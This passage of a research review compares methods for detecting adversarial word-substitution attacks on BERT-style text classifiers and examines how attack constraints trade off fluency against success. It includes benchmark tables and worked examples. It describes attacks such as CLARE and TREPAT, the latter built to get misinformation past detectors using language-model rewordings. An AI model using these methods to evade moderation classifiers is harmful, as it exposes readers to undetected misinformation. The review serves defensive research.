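FGWS and RTD-Guard both use odd wording to choose which words to change, then flag the text if changing them shifts the victim classifier's output enough. A review full of rare words therefore passes if RoBERTa or BERT gives much the same output without them. Perplexity-based detection looks only at how unusual the language is and does much worse, which suggests that the classifier's response provides a large part of the evidence.

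The comparison is confounded, however, because the detectors also differ in how they measure oddness. Perplexity averages over the whole text, while ELECTRA scores each token in context. A better test would score each text by ELECTRA's replacement probabilities alone, for instance the five highest, and compare the result with the full method. The ablation experiments in *RTD-Guard* vary how the method removes words, how it finds them and the size of the discriminator, but they don't include this test. ELECTRA alone might work far better than GPT-2's perplexity, or it might also flag unaltered texts that contain unusual names.

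A different comparison comes from a detector that doesn't look for odd words first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, propose MLMD, which masks every word in turn and has RoBERTa suggest three words for each gap. For a text of *n* words, this gives 3*n* new versions. The score is the share of them that receive a different label from the original:

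$$S = \frac{1}{3n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathbb{I}\big[z(x) \neq z(u_i^j)\big]$$

Here $z(x)$ is the classifier's label for the text, $u_i^j$ is the text with word *i* replaced by its *j*-th suggestion, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise. A clean text should keep its label almost every time, while an adversarial example should lose it whenever RoBERTa replaces one of the words the attack depends on. A 40-word news item whose label changes in 12 of its 120 versions would score 0.1.

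Zhang and colleagues tested MLMD on 500 clean and 500 adversarial texts for each combination of dataset, attack and victim. On AG News with BERT as the victim, MLMD's F1 was 0.985 against TextFooler and 0.961 against PWWS, compared with 0.868 and 0.885 for FGWS. FGWS scored slightly higher in one case, on IMDB reviews that PWWS had altered to fool a convolutional network (0.905 compared with 0.903). MLMD also detected misspellings, with an F1 of 0.950 for TextBugger and 0.940 for DeepWordBug on AG News. FGWS has no results for those attacks because it can't find synonyms for many misspelt words. These F1 scores aren't comparable with those from the shared benchmark, since Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 instead of fixing the false positive rate.

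MLMD needs 120 queries for a 40-word text, while RTD-Guard needs two. Most of MLMD's queries add little. For about 70% of the words in AG News texts from the TextFooler test, at most one of the three replacements changed the label, and ignoring these words hardly affected detection. A faster version, GradMLMD, uses the classifier's gradients to select 30% of the words and performs almost as well. Testing the words that matter to the classifier is therefore enough for detection, whether or not they look odd. RTD-Guard selects odd words instead and gets a similar result, because in an adversarial example these are largely the same words.

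Other detectors feed both kinds of evidence into a trained classifier. Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba (2023), in *Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)*, combine word frequencies with measures of how much BERT or RoBERTa relies on each word. Their detector had a median F1 of 0.92 across four datasets and seven attacks, and it passes difficult cases to a human analyst. They also give an example that would be hard to catch from the wording, because the altered sentence reads naturally and keeps its meaning. Changing "excellent" to "first-class" in "The Fish N Chips are excellent" made BERT call a positive restaurant review negative.

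### Names, rare terms and short texts

Text that hasn't been attacked also contains rare words, most often names. One SST-2 review describes "a tony hawk skating video" set to "jersey shore techno". FGWS treated the skateboarder's name as two rare words and replaced it with "kevin pitch", and it replaced "jersey shore techno" with "new sea music". After these changes, RoBERTa's label went from negative, with 83.6% confidence, to positive, and FGWS wrongly flagged the review.

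Ordinary words can cause the same problem. In a review of a concert DVD, FGWS changed "i wholeheartedly recommend this dvd" to "i disagree recommend this dvd", and "a small consolation" to "a small win". RoBERTa had labelled the original review positive with 99.4% confidence, but it narrowly labelled the changed version negative. The detector's own bad synonyms caused the shift. They come from the same kinds of word lists that produce many of the bad substitutions in attacks.

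The check on the classifier's response does prevent many such errors. In another clean review, FGWS changed "candidate" to "nomination" and "stump speech" to "stamp words". The sentence became nonsense, but RoBERTa's confidence that the review was positive stayed very high, so FGWS did not flag the review. When Mozes and colleagues applied FGWS's replacements to all the unaltered texts, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2.

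Masking an odd word disturbs a clean text less than replacing it. According to Zhu and colleagues, the tokens that ELECTRA scores as oddest in clean text are mostly proper nouns, rare terms and connecting words, which seldom determine the label. Some aren't words. In a story about the German chancellor's family, the discriminator masked parts of "#39;", left over from a badly converted apostrophe. Removing such tokens has little effect on a news story's topic or a review's sentiment. But if a short news item mentions sport only through a player's name, masking the name may cause a large shift in a topic classifier's confidence, even though the text is clean.

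A false positive rate of 10% would be too high for most services, since it means flagging one unaltered text in ten. With false positives limited to 1% or 5%, FGWS caught 34% to 90% of the altered IMDB reviews and 32% to 67% of the altered SST-2 sentences, depending on the attack and the limit. Mozes and colleagues consider this useful, but at the 1% limit FGWS would miss about two-thirds of the altered texts from some attacks.

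Short texts are harder for every detector that Yoo and colleagues tried. On SST-2, FGWS had an AUC of about 0.60 against BAE and 0.74 against TextFooler, compared with about 0.71 and 0.87 for IMDB reviews altered to fool BERT. A 16-word sentence gives a detector little context to judge which word is odd, and that word may be the only one that carries an opinion. Changing it can then shift the classifier's output as much in a clean text as in an altered one. RTD-Guard has no published results on SST-2, which would be a severe test because its five masks would cover nearly a third of a typical sentence, compared with about 3% of a typical IMDB review and 11% of an AG News story.

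## Detection experiments that watch the classifier's response

A word-substitution attack normally stops as soon as the victim classifier's label changes. The altered text therefore tends to lie just past the decision boundary, where the old and new labels are almost equally probable. Several substitutions moved it there, so undoing one can restore the original label. A defender can test for this fragility without judging whether any word sounds odd.

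### How one word restores the label

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, give an example from IMDB. A reviewer calls a film "the worst trash I have ever seen" and "a sick joke". An attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and DistilBERT's label went from negative to positive. Mosca and colleagues then hid one word at a time behind an "unknown" symbol and computed what they call the word-level differential reaction, or WDR:

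$$\mathrm{WDR}(x_i) = f(x \setminus x_i)_{y^*} - \max_{y \neq y^*} f(x \setminus x_i)_y$$

Here $f(x \setminus x_i)_y$ is the classifier's logit for label $y$ when word $x_i$ is hidden. A logit is the raw score that the softmax turns into a probability. The label of the full text is $y^*$, so WDR is the logit for $y^*$ minus the highest logit among the other labels, both computed with the word hidden. A negative value means that hiding the word changes the label.

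| Hidden word | Lead in the original review | Lead in the altered review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" or "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" or "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

The classifier still labels the original review negative when any one of these words is hidden. It labels the altered review negative again when either "tough" or "silly" is hidden. The attack did not change "absolutely", but hiding that word in the altered review reduces the wrong label's lead from 4.02 to 0.79, while hiding it in the original makes almost no difference. With two labels, a lead of 4.02 corresponds to a probability of 98%, so a text can be fragile even when the classifier gives the wrong label a high probability.

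Masking random tokens, without trying to find the substitutions, often restores the correct label. Hauser and colleagues masked 5% of the tokens in altered texts, about two words of an AG News story, and restored the correct label in 63% of the successful attacks on AG News and 59% on Yelp. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by only one or two percentage points. Masking 30% of the tokens worked less well on AG News, restoring 50% of the labels and cutting accuracy on unaltered texts to 76%.

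### Low confidence as an alarm

If altered texts lie close to the boundary, many of them should be detectable from the classifier's probabilities. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, tested this on Yoo and colleagues' benchmark. The probability of the predicted label was mostly close to 1 for clean texts, but for adversarial examples it was spread over the whole possible range, which starts at 0.5 for two labels and 0.25 for four.

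A detector can flag every text for which the classifier's top probability is too low. This method needs one query, no training and no language model. On IMDB, it had an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98 against TextFooler, PWWS and BAE.

### RDE: an unlikely position for the label

Yoo and colleagues published a more elaborate detector, robust density estimation (RDE), with their benchmark. It uses the features that the classifier computes just before it chooses a label, which for BERT are 768 numbers per text. Training gives texts with the same label similar features, so an altered text that has barely crossed the boundary into a new label should have features unlike those of most texts with that label.

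RDE describes each label's texts with a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. If $\mu_k$ is the mean of the features for label *k* and $\Sigma_k$ is their covariance, the density at a point *z* is

$$p(z \mid k) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)\right)$$

The covariance measures how widely the texts spread in each direction, and the same displacement counts for more where they spread less. Moving 0.5 units is half a standard deviation in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but five standard deviations where it is 0.1.

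The method has four steps:

1. Run 8,000 training texts through the classifier and store their features.
2. Use kernel principal component analysis to reduce each text's features to 100 numbers. This keeps the main patterns of variation, including curved ones that the ordinary linear version misses.
3. For each label, find the subset of texts, slightly more than half, whose covariance has the smallest determinant. These texts lie close together, and RDE estimates the mean and covariance from them alone.
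4. For a new text, compute the same 100 numbers and the density under the Gaussian for the label that the classifier gave it. Flag the text if the density is too low.

The second and third steps deal with defects in the raw features. In some directions the variance was as small as $10^{-12}$, a standard deviation of one millionth, so an error of one thousandth in the estimated mean would count as 1,000 standard deviations. Outliers in the training data also pull the mean away from the main cluster and inflate the covariance. On Yelp reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT, a plain Gaussian without these two steps had an AUC of 0.67, while RDE reached 0.96. With RoBERTa the plain version did almost as well as RDE, so the defects don't affect every classifier equally.

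Fitting RDE takes about 25 seconds and requires no adversarial examples. Yoo and colleagues compared it with perplexity, FGWS and the plain Gaussian on 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier. RDE had the highest AUC in all but one, PWWS on SST-2 with BERT, where FGWS scored 0.867 and RDE 0.866. The table compares RDE with perplexity and Chiang and Lee's top-probability test for attacks on BERT. Chiang and Lee drew their own samples from the benchmark, so small differences mean little.

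| Dataset | Attack | Perplexity | Top probability | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | TextFooler | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| IMDB | PWWS | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| IMDB | BAE | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| IMDB | TF-Adj | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| AG News | PWWS | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| AG News | BAE | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| AG News | TF-Adj | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
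| SST-2 | TextFooler | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| SST-2 | BAE | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Against TextFooler and PWWS, the classifier's top probability works about as well as RDE. Much of what RDE detects there may therefore be low confidence. RDE does better mainly against BAE on AG News and against TF-Adj. It also works on misspellings, with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93 on a character-level attack that detection by perplexity largely failed to catch.

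Results with RoBERTa were similar. Like detectors in general, RDE was weaker on single sentences. Across BERT and RoBERTa, its AUC was 0.95 to 0.99 on IMDB but 0.81 to 0.90 on SST-2's single sentences. At a 10% false positive rate on SST-2 with BERT, RDE caught only 48% of BAE's adversarial examples and 54% of PWWS's, while FGWS caught 80% of PWWS's.

### WDR: hiding every word in turn

Mosca and colleagues turned their measure into a detector. They compute the WDR of every word in a text, sort the values and pass them to a small trained model made of 29 shallow decision trees. The trees receive only these measurements of the classifier's response, not the text, and sorting removes all information about which word produced which value.

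One detector was trained on 3,000 IMDB reviews, half of which PWWS had altered to fool DistilBERT, and was then used in other settings without retraining. F1 here is the average of the scores for adversarial and clean texts.

| Test | F1, WDR | F1, FGWS |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, PWWS, as in training | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| IMDB, BAE | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| AG News, BAE | 0.81 | 0.56 |
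| Yelp, TextFooler, BERT as victim | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| MR, PWWS | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| MR, BAE | 0.69 | 0.29 |

PWWS and BAE choose very different words, but a detector trained on PWWS still recognised most of BAE's adversarial examples. The two attacks must therefore produce similar responses in the classifier. An analysis of the trees showed that the first three values in the sorted list mattered most. Mosca and colleagues think this is because replacing two or three words is enough to change the label of most sentences.

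WDR performs poorly on MR because MR's texts are single sentences. Hiding "dull" in "a dull film" removes the only evidence that the review is negative, so the classifier responds much as it does when a substituted word is hidden. WDR caught 85% of PWWS's adversarial examples on MR, but that rate and the F1 of 0.74 together imply that it also flagged roughly a third of the clean sentences.

### GradMask: hiding the words with the steepest gradients

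GradMask, which Moon, Joty and Chi introduced in 2022, avoids testing every word by using the classifier's gradients. The gradient for word *t* is

$$g_t = \nabla_{x_t} \mathcal{L}(x, y)$$

where $x_t$ is the word's embedding and $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's loss for label *y*. A large gradient means that a small change to the embedding would change the loss a lot. GradMask masks the words with the largest gradients and flags the text if the classifier's confidence shifts far enough. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) describes a defence that uses gradients in the same way, on the reasoning that the most influential words in an attacked text are probably the attacker's. Its aim is to classify the text correctly, and it masks a random selection from the top-ranked words.

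Zhu and colleagues, who tested GradMask against their own RTD-Guard, point out two weaknesses in GradMask. First, the attacker ranked the words by their effect on the correct label, but the defender has only the wrong label and must compute the gradients from it. Second, in clean texts the largest gradients belong to the words that carry the meaning, such as the adjectives in a review, so masking several of them changes the label. GradMask therefore worked best when it masked a single word, or two for TF-Adj, and lost accuracy as it masked more. RTD-Guard, which masks words that look out of place, could mask more without this loss.

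### Synonyms, votes and a second classifier

Some detectors need only the classifier's label. Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues introduced one in *VoteTRANS* (2023). It makes many versions of a text by replacing words with synonyms and compares their labels with the label of the input. It needs no training, but the number of queries grows with the number of words multiplied by the number of replacements tried for each, so a 40-word story with ten synonyms per word would take 400 queries. In *CheckHARD*, Nguyen-Son, Ung and colleagues describe a related detector that replaces single words, corrects the label and suggests which words the attack changed.

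Randomly replacing several words at once needs fewer versions. Wang, Xiong and He (2022), in *Detecting textual adversarial examples through randomized substitution and vote*, argue that the substitutions in an adversarial example depend on one another, because the search chose each one to work with those already in place. Random synonyms break up this combination. Their detector takes the vote by adding up the classifier's logits for each label over the resulting versions.

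A defender can also compare the outputs of two classifiers. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) flags a text when the classifiers' probabilities across all labels differ by more than a threshold. Comparing only the predicted labels would miss attacks that fool both classifiers. In one example, both classifiers labelled the original sentence positive but labelled the altered version, "a delightful childish trifle that can bring laughter and a smile", negative. Their probabilities still differed enough for the detector to flag the sentence. The method then generates changed versions of a flagged text until a statistical test indicates that it has recovered the true label.

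### A defence that averages over random copies

Hauser and colleagues used the same fragility to correct labels. The first of their two steps is the retraining on random substitutions described earlier. The second step takes place when a text arrives. The program makes eight copies and, in each, replaces 40% of the words other than stop words with random neighbours from the counter-fitted embedding space. It adds up the logits for each label over the copies and chooses the label with the highest total:

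$$y = \arg\max_j \sum_{i=1}^{8} l_j(s_i)$$

where $l_j(s_i)$ is the logit for label *j* on copy $s_i$. The table shows BERT's accuracy on unaltered text and TextFooler's success rate.

| Defence | Accuracy, AG News | TextFooler, AG News | Accuracy, Yelp | TextFooler, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 85.0% | 97.3% | 90.5% |
| Retraining | 94.8% | 52.4% | 97.1% | 29.8% |
| Retraining and random copies | 93.8% | 3.9% | 96.6% | 4.4% |
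| Retraining and 5% random masks | 93.7% | 14.1% | 95.4% | 10.2% |
| Random copies only | 87.9% | 10.3% | 94.5% | 6.1% |

The success rates of PWWS and BERT-Attack also fell below 5% when the attacks could use only words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original. The retraining is necessary because an ordinary classifier mislabels too many clean texts when 40% of their words change. After retraining, clean texts nearly always keep their labels even when far more words are changed than the attack would change, while most adversarial examples lose their incorrect ones. Four copies restored almost as many labels as 32, so the method can use even less computation.

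The conditions favour the defence in two ways. First, the defence draws its random words from the same space as TextFooler and uses the same similarity threshold. Second, the attacks searched for adversarial texts using the classifier without the random copies, which Hauser and colleagues applied only to the finished texts. An attacker who queried the complete system would look for texts that are still misclassified after the averaging. Hauser and colleagues expect this to be difficult because the random answers would make it harder to find the right words to replace. Wang and colleagues let an attack query their detector on AG News and found that the detector still performed well, they believe for the same reason.

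### What each detector needs

Zhu and colleagues ran RDE, GradMask and WDR on the same adversarial examples against BERT. The AUC ranges cover four attacks on each of AG News, IMDB and Yelp, and the times are for 2,444 AG News texts. Zhu and colleagues left VoteTRANS out of the accuracy tests because it needed too many queries.

| Detector | What it needs from the classifier | Runs of the classifier per text | Time | AUC |
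|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDE | Internal features | 1 | 64 seconds | 0.944–0.980 |
| GradMask | Gradients | 2 | 168 seconds | 0.937–0.982 |
| WDR | Logits | 1 per word | 384 seconds | 0.953–0.975 |
| VoteTRANS | Labels | 1 per word and synonym | – | – |

BERT alone took 9 seconds to label these texts. The three detectors differ little in accuracy, so running time and requirements matter more in choosing among them. WDR is the slowest and needs adversarial examples for training. RDE is the fastest but needs the classifier's internal features, which a company running its own classifier already has but a customer of a commercial service cannot see.

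### Does the language or the classifier give the attack away?

On IMDB and AG News, GPT-2 perplexity has an AUC of only 0.67 to 0.73 against BAE and TF-Adj, while RDE reaches 0.97 to 0.99, so perplexity can't account for what RDE detects. The wording may still matter, because the classifier computes its features from the words, and an odd word might give a text unusual features even if the label stayed the same.

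Chiang and Lee's measurements inside the classifier make that less likely. They fitted Gaussians to the features in each of its 12 layers and checked where adversarial examples began to differ from clean texts. The two were almost indistinguishable in the early layers. The difference appeared abruptly around the tenth layer and was usually clearest in the last, where the AUC was at least 0.8 for TextFooler and PWWS in most cases and at least 0.7 for BAE. The sign that RDE relies on therefore arises close to where the classifier chooses a label. However, they represented each text by a single list of numbers per layer, which could hide a few odd words in a 160-word review, just as an average perplexity does.

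Failed attacks draw substitutions from the same candidate sets as successful ones but leave the label unchanged, so if RDE responded mainly to odd wording, it should flag both almost equally often. When Yoo and colleagues included failed attempts among the texts to detect, RDE's performance dropped sharply for BAE and TF-Adj, which fail most often. It hardly changed for TextFooler and PWWS, which had few failures to add. These results favour the classifier's response over odd wording as the explanation for what RDE detects, but Yoo and colleagues caution that some failed attempts are almost identical to the clean text. A detector based on language would miss those too.

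A decisive experiment would pair each successful attack with a failed one that has the same number of substitutions and equally unnatural wording, as measured by perplexity and ELECTRA's replacement scores. Each detector would then be tested on how well it separates each group from clean text. A detector that picks up unnatural wording should do equally well on both groups, while one that relies on the classifier's response should fall to an AUC near 0.5 on the failed attacks. The reverse comparison would use clean, ordinarily worded texts that the classifier is unsure about. None of the published tests of these detectors controls for unnatural wording in this way.

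Until someone runs it, the evidence supports only the limited conclusion that most of the detectability of BAE and TF-Adj in these benchmarks depends on the classifier's response. Measures of language alone perform poorly on these attacks, while the classifier's top probability alone often performs well. For TextFooler and PWWS on AG News, both kinds of evidence are strong. The benchmarks also favour detectors that use the classifier's response, since every adversarial example in them has, by definition, changed the label. Zhang and colleagues attribute MLMD's results to adversarial examples deviating from normal text, but its score counts changes of label, so its good results don't establish that the language itself is abnormal.

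### Unusual texts that nobody attacked

Chiang and Lee tested whether detection based on a classifier's response flags unusual text as an attack, as searching for rare words sometimes does. For the unusual text, they used datasets that the classifier had not trained on, such as news stories given to a classifier of film reviews. They compared 500 of these texts with 500 clean and 500 adversarial ones.

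Texts from another dataset stood out from the first layer onwards. In the second layer, a Gaussian separated them from the combined clean and adversarial texts with an AUC of 0.86 to 1.00, lowest for SST-2 sentences given to the AG News classifier. Counting words was much less reliable. Adversarial examples shared so much vocabulary with clean texts that their word counts looked alike, and IMDB reviews could score closer to the AG News training data than genuine AG News stories did.

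The top probability does not consistently separate unusual text from attacks. The AG News classifier was often quite confident about film-review sentences, which fit none of its four topics, but with other combinations of classifier and text source, the classifier was unsure. Chiang and Lee therefore first use the second layer to remove texts from a different source, then use the top probability to separate adversarial examples from the rest. RDE lacks the first step and would presumably flag many news stories as attacks, since they stayed far from film reviews even in the last layer of the IMDB classifier.

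Text from a different dataset is an extreme kind of unusual text. This study did not include harder cases, such as honest reviews written in dialect, by language learners or with heavy slang. It also did not examine ambivalent reviews separately. When a review praises the acting and criticises the plot, the classifier may give its top label a low probability and change that label when one word is missing. WDR's many false alarms on single sentences suggest that detectors of this kind would flag such reviews, even when every word is common and correctly used.

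## Experiments with attacks restricted to leave fewer odd words

A word-substitution attack leaves fewer odd words if it must use close synonyms, keep the grammar correct or produce fluent phrases. Each requirement also rules out some substitutions that would have changed the classifier's label, so the attack succeeds less often. How far the success rate falls depends on the requirement and on where the attack gets its words.

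### What each test costs TextFooler

Morris and colleagues based TF-Adj, a stricter version of TextFooler, on human ratings. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 between words and 0.98 between texts, and allows no new errors detected by LanguageTool. They ran both attacks against BERT on three sets of reviews and on SNLI and MNLI, two collections of sentence pairs in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other. Then they dropped TF-Adj's tests one at a time. The table shows the success rates.

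| Dataset | TextFooler | TF-Adj | No word test | No sentence test | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

The word test weakens the attack the most. Without it, but with the other two tests still in force, the attack did slightly better on IMDB than TextFooler itself. Changing one word barely moves the vector for a long review, which may be why the sentence test alone stopped so little there. With the word test, the attack can make only mild substitutions and presumably needs several, which together move the vector further.

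Dropping the grammar check added less than two percentage points on any dataset. Requiring fully correct grammar may make a bigger difference than that, because LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms.

On MR, Morris and colleagues combined TF-Adj's tests with the genetic attack's more thorough search. The success rate rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%, while the number of queries per text rose from 27 to about 4,400. TF-Adj therefore fails mainly because few permitted words would change the label, not because its search misses them. Under TextFooler's looser tests, the genetic search also succeeded more often than TextFooler's search (95.0% versus 91.1%), so TextFooler's higher published success rate came from the tests.

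Yoo and colleagues found similar results when they built their benchmark. TF-Adj succeeded against BERT on 11% of IMDB reviews and 5% of AG News stories, compared with 99% and 81% for TextFooler. Its success rate on SST-2 was also 5%, so 1,700 sentences yielded only about 80 adversarial examples.

The few texts TF-Adj produces seem to be better training material than TextFooler's. From 9,595 MR training sentences, TextFooler made 7,382 adversarial examples and TF-Adj made 825. BERT's accuracy on new sentences fell when Morris and colleagues added TextFooler's examples to its training data and rose slightly when they added TF-Adj's. The difference could be explained if many of TextFooler's texts no longer fit their original labels, but TextFooler's set was also about nine times larger. Neither set made BERT noticeably harder to attack.

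### Keeping only related words

TF-Adj's word test is strict, but adding even a lenient test has a large effect on attacks that had none. The table shows the results of Hauser and colleagues applying TextFooler's minimum word similarity of 0.5 to the other three attacks.

| Attack | AG News, original | AG News, related words only | Yelp, original | Yelp, related words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
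| PWWS | 64.95% | 16.38% | 92.23% | 33.26% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.43% | 20.72% | 93.47% | 49.53% |
| BAE | 14.27% | 0.32% | 31.50% | 0.41% |

PWWS and BERT-Attack lost about three-quarters of their successes on AG News. BAE lost nearly all of its successes because a replacement now had to be among BERT's proposals, be close to the original word and pass BAE's strict test of sentence similarity, and few words meet all three conditions.

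Hauser and colleagues then tightened TextFooler in steps, always comparing the altered text with the original rather than the previous version. They repeated each attack on a BERT classifier they had retrained on texts with random neighbouring words.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | AG News | AG News, retrained | Yelp | Yelp, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 88.8% | 55.6% | 91.4% | 38.5% |
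| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 16.1% | 49.2% | 13.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 10.8% | 42.6% | 10.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 7.1% | 25.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 4.5% | 11.1% | 2.9% |

As the minimum similarity rises, the attacks' success rate falls steadily but doesn't reach zero. All four attacks tended to use words of low similarity when allowed, so each increase in the minimum removes the words they would otherwise have used most.

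Retraining prevented roughly a third to a half of the restricted attacks' successes on AG News and about 70% to 75% on Yelp. So even fairly close synonyms had fooled BERT partly because it had not learned from its labelled examples to treat them like the words they replaced. The synonyms' rarity may be one reason, but the retraining used common neighbours as well as rare ones, so it can't show whether rarity mattered.

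Hauser and colleagues argue that an attack that succeeds 10% to 20% of the time with valid examples would be more useful to researchers than one that succeeds 80% to 90% of the time with nonsensical words. They conclude that BERT is much more robust than the literature on attacks suggests. Morris and colleagues reach a similar view, but do not settle how robust BERT would be against attacks that paraphrase more freely while keeping meaning and grammar.

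### Better words or merely fewer?

These results don't establish that natural wording and a changed label conflict. Let *A* be the set of altered texts that pass an attack's tests, and *A′* the set that remains after the tests become stricter. Then

$$A' \subseteq A$$

and an attacker who tried every text could find nothing in *A′* that was not already in *A*. Any additional test will lower the success rate or leave it unchanged, even a test that rejects words by drawing lots.

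Having fewer candidate words can by itself greatly reduce an attack's success rate. An attack with 50 candidates for a word, each with a 2% chance of changing the label, succeeds 64% of the time. If a test leaves five candidates, each as effective as before, the chance falls to $1 - 0.98^5$, or about 10%. TF-Adj's success rate fell by a similar amount, and a drop of that size can occur even if how natural a word is has no link to how well it fools the classifier.

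Mozes and colleagues wanted to know whether FGWS would still work if substitutes were as frequent as the words they replaced. In preliminary tests, for which they published no figures, this restriction weakened the attacks so much that the researchers left the question for future work.

None of these experiments includes a control that removes the same number of candidates at random, so they show a trade-off for the candidate lists they used but don't prove that every attack has one.

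### Fluent words from the context

If attacks fail because there are too few natural candidates, generating more of them should help. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, tested this with an attack called CLARE. It can replace a word, insert a new one or merge two neighbouring words into one, using a masked language model to fill the gap. CLARE keeps the words to which the model assigns a high enough probability and that leave the whole text similar enough to the original. It then applies the changes that most lower the classifier's probability for the correct label.

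For comparison, Li and colleagues also tested TextFooler with a filter that uses the language model GPT-2 to reject words that don't fit. All the attacks targeted BERT. The settings differ from those of earlier experiments, so these figures are best compared only with one another.

| Attack | Success, AG News | Words changed | Perplexity | New grammatical errors per text | Success, Yelp | Perplexity, Yelp |
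|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | – | – | 62.8 | – | – | 51.5 |
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331.3 | 1.43 | 77.0% | 163.3 |
| TextFooler with filter | 23.1% | 21.9% | 144.6 | 1.07 | 34.0% | 90.0 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 90.6 | 0.25 | 71.8% | 90.8 |
| CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 | 79.7% | 83.5 |
| CLARE without fluency test | 95.7% | 6.8% | 162.8 | 0.71 | – | – |

With the filter, TextFooler succeeded less than half as often, and its texts on AG News still had more than twice the perplexity of unaltered stories. CLARE succeeded more often than TextFooler, and its texts on AG News had about a quarter of the perplexity of TextFooler's. An attack can therefore succeed without wording that odd.

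Requiring fluency still lowers the success rate. When Li and colleagues removed CLARE's fluency test, its success rate rose from 79% to 96% and the perplexity of its output nearly doubled. The loss of success is smaller than it was for TextFooler, probably because CLARE has more fluent options. A version that could only replace words succeeded on 67% of the stories. Adding insertions and merges raised this to 79% with almost the same perplexity, which suggests that a shortage of candidates causes part of the trade-off between fluency and success.

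CLARE's texts are fluent but can change the original meaning. Its sentence-similarity test did little, since removing it raised the success rate by only three points. In one example, a character snaps her fingers and says a word, "but nothing happened". BERT had to classify how this relates to the statement that she became frustrated when the spell didn't work. CLARE changed the text to "nothing unexpected happened", and BERT's prediction went from "neutral" to "contradiction". The new wording suggests that the spell went as planned, so the new prediction is arguably right.

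Human ratings of CLARE depend on the task. Li and colleagues showed judges 300 AG News stories that both CLARE and TextFooler had altered successfully. Judges preferred CLARE's version for closeness in meaning to the original in 56% of responses and TextFooler's in 16%. For fluency and grammar, they preferred CLARE's in 42% and TextFooler's in 9%, and were neutral in nearly half. The labels they assigned matched the original labels for 68% of CLARE's stories, 70% of TextFooler's and 71% of the unaltered ones, so the alterations had preserved the topics.

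CLARE preserved sentiment less well. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people gave the original label to CLARE's reviews far less often than to TextFooler's, and they suspected that a computer had altered them almost as often as they did with TextFooler's. Most of CLARE's edits on AG News affected nouns. A news story can keep its topic after losing a few nouns, but the sentiment of a short review may depend on a single adjective.

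### Rewordings by large language models

A large language model can reword a whole phrase, such as "is resulting in" to "has caused", whereas a masked language model fills one gap at a time. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) uses such rewordings in an attack called TREPAT. A language model with 1 to 9 billion parameters rewords each part of the text, and a program splits the rewordings into small changes and searches for a combination that changes the classifier's label.

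They tested TREPAT on classifiers for four kinds of misinformation, with a limit of 50 queries per text to imitate the restrictions on a social media account. The success rates in the table are for attacks on BERT. The last two columns show how often two linguists, when they had a preference, chose TREPAT's text over one from the best older attack. The linguists compared texts made for four different classifiers.

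| Task | Average words | Success, BERT-Attack | Success, TREPAT | Preferred for meaning | Preferred for naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 64% | 53% |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 30.9% | 44.4% | 66% | 40% |
| Rumours | 320 | 5.3% | 14.2% | 69% | 52% |
| Partisan news | 709 | 0% | 18.5% | 75% | 59% |

TREPAT's lead grows with the length of the text because BERT-Attack uses up its queries ranking the words. With 250 queries, an older attack designed for unlimited access had the advantage. The success rates are therefore evidence that TREPAT uses queries efficiently, but they provide little evidence about whether natural wording makes an attack more or less effective.

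The linguists clearly preferred TREPAT for meaning. In one propaganda text it changed "verified facts" to "confirmed data", while BERT-Attack changed "Guardian", the name of a newspaper, to "forward". For naturalness, their preferences were nearly even, and on fact-checking they favoured the older attacks. The judgements were also unreliable. When both linguists chose a side, they agreed on naturalness 63% of the time, and chance agreement would be 50%.

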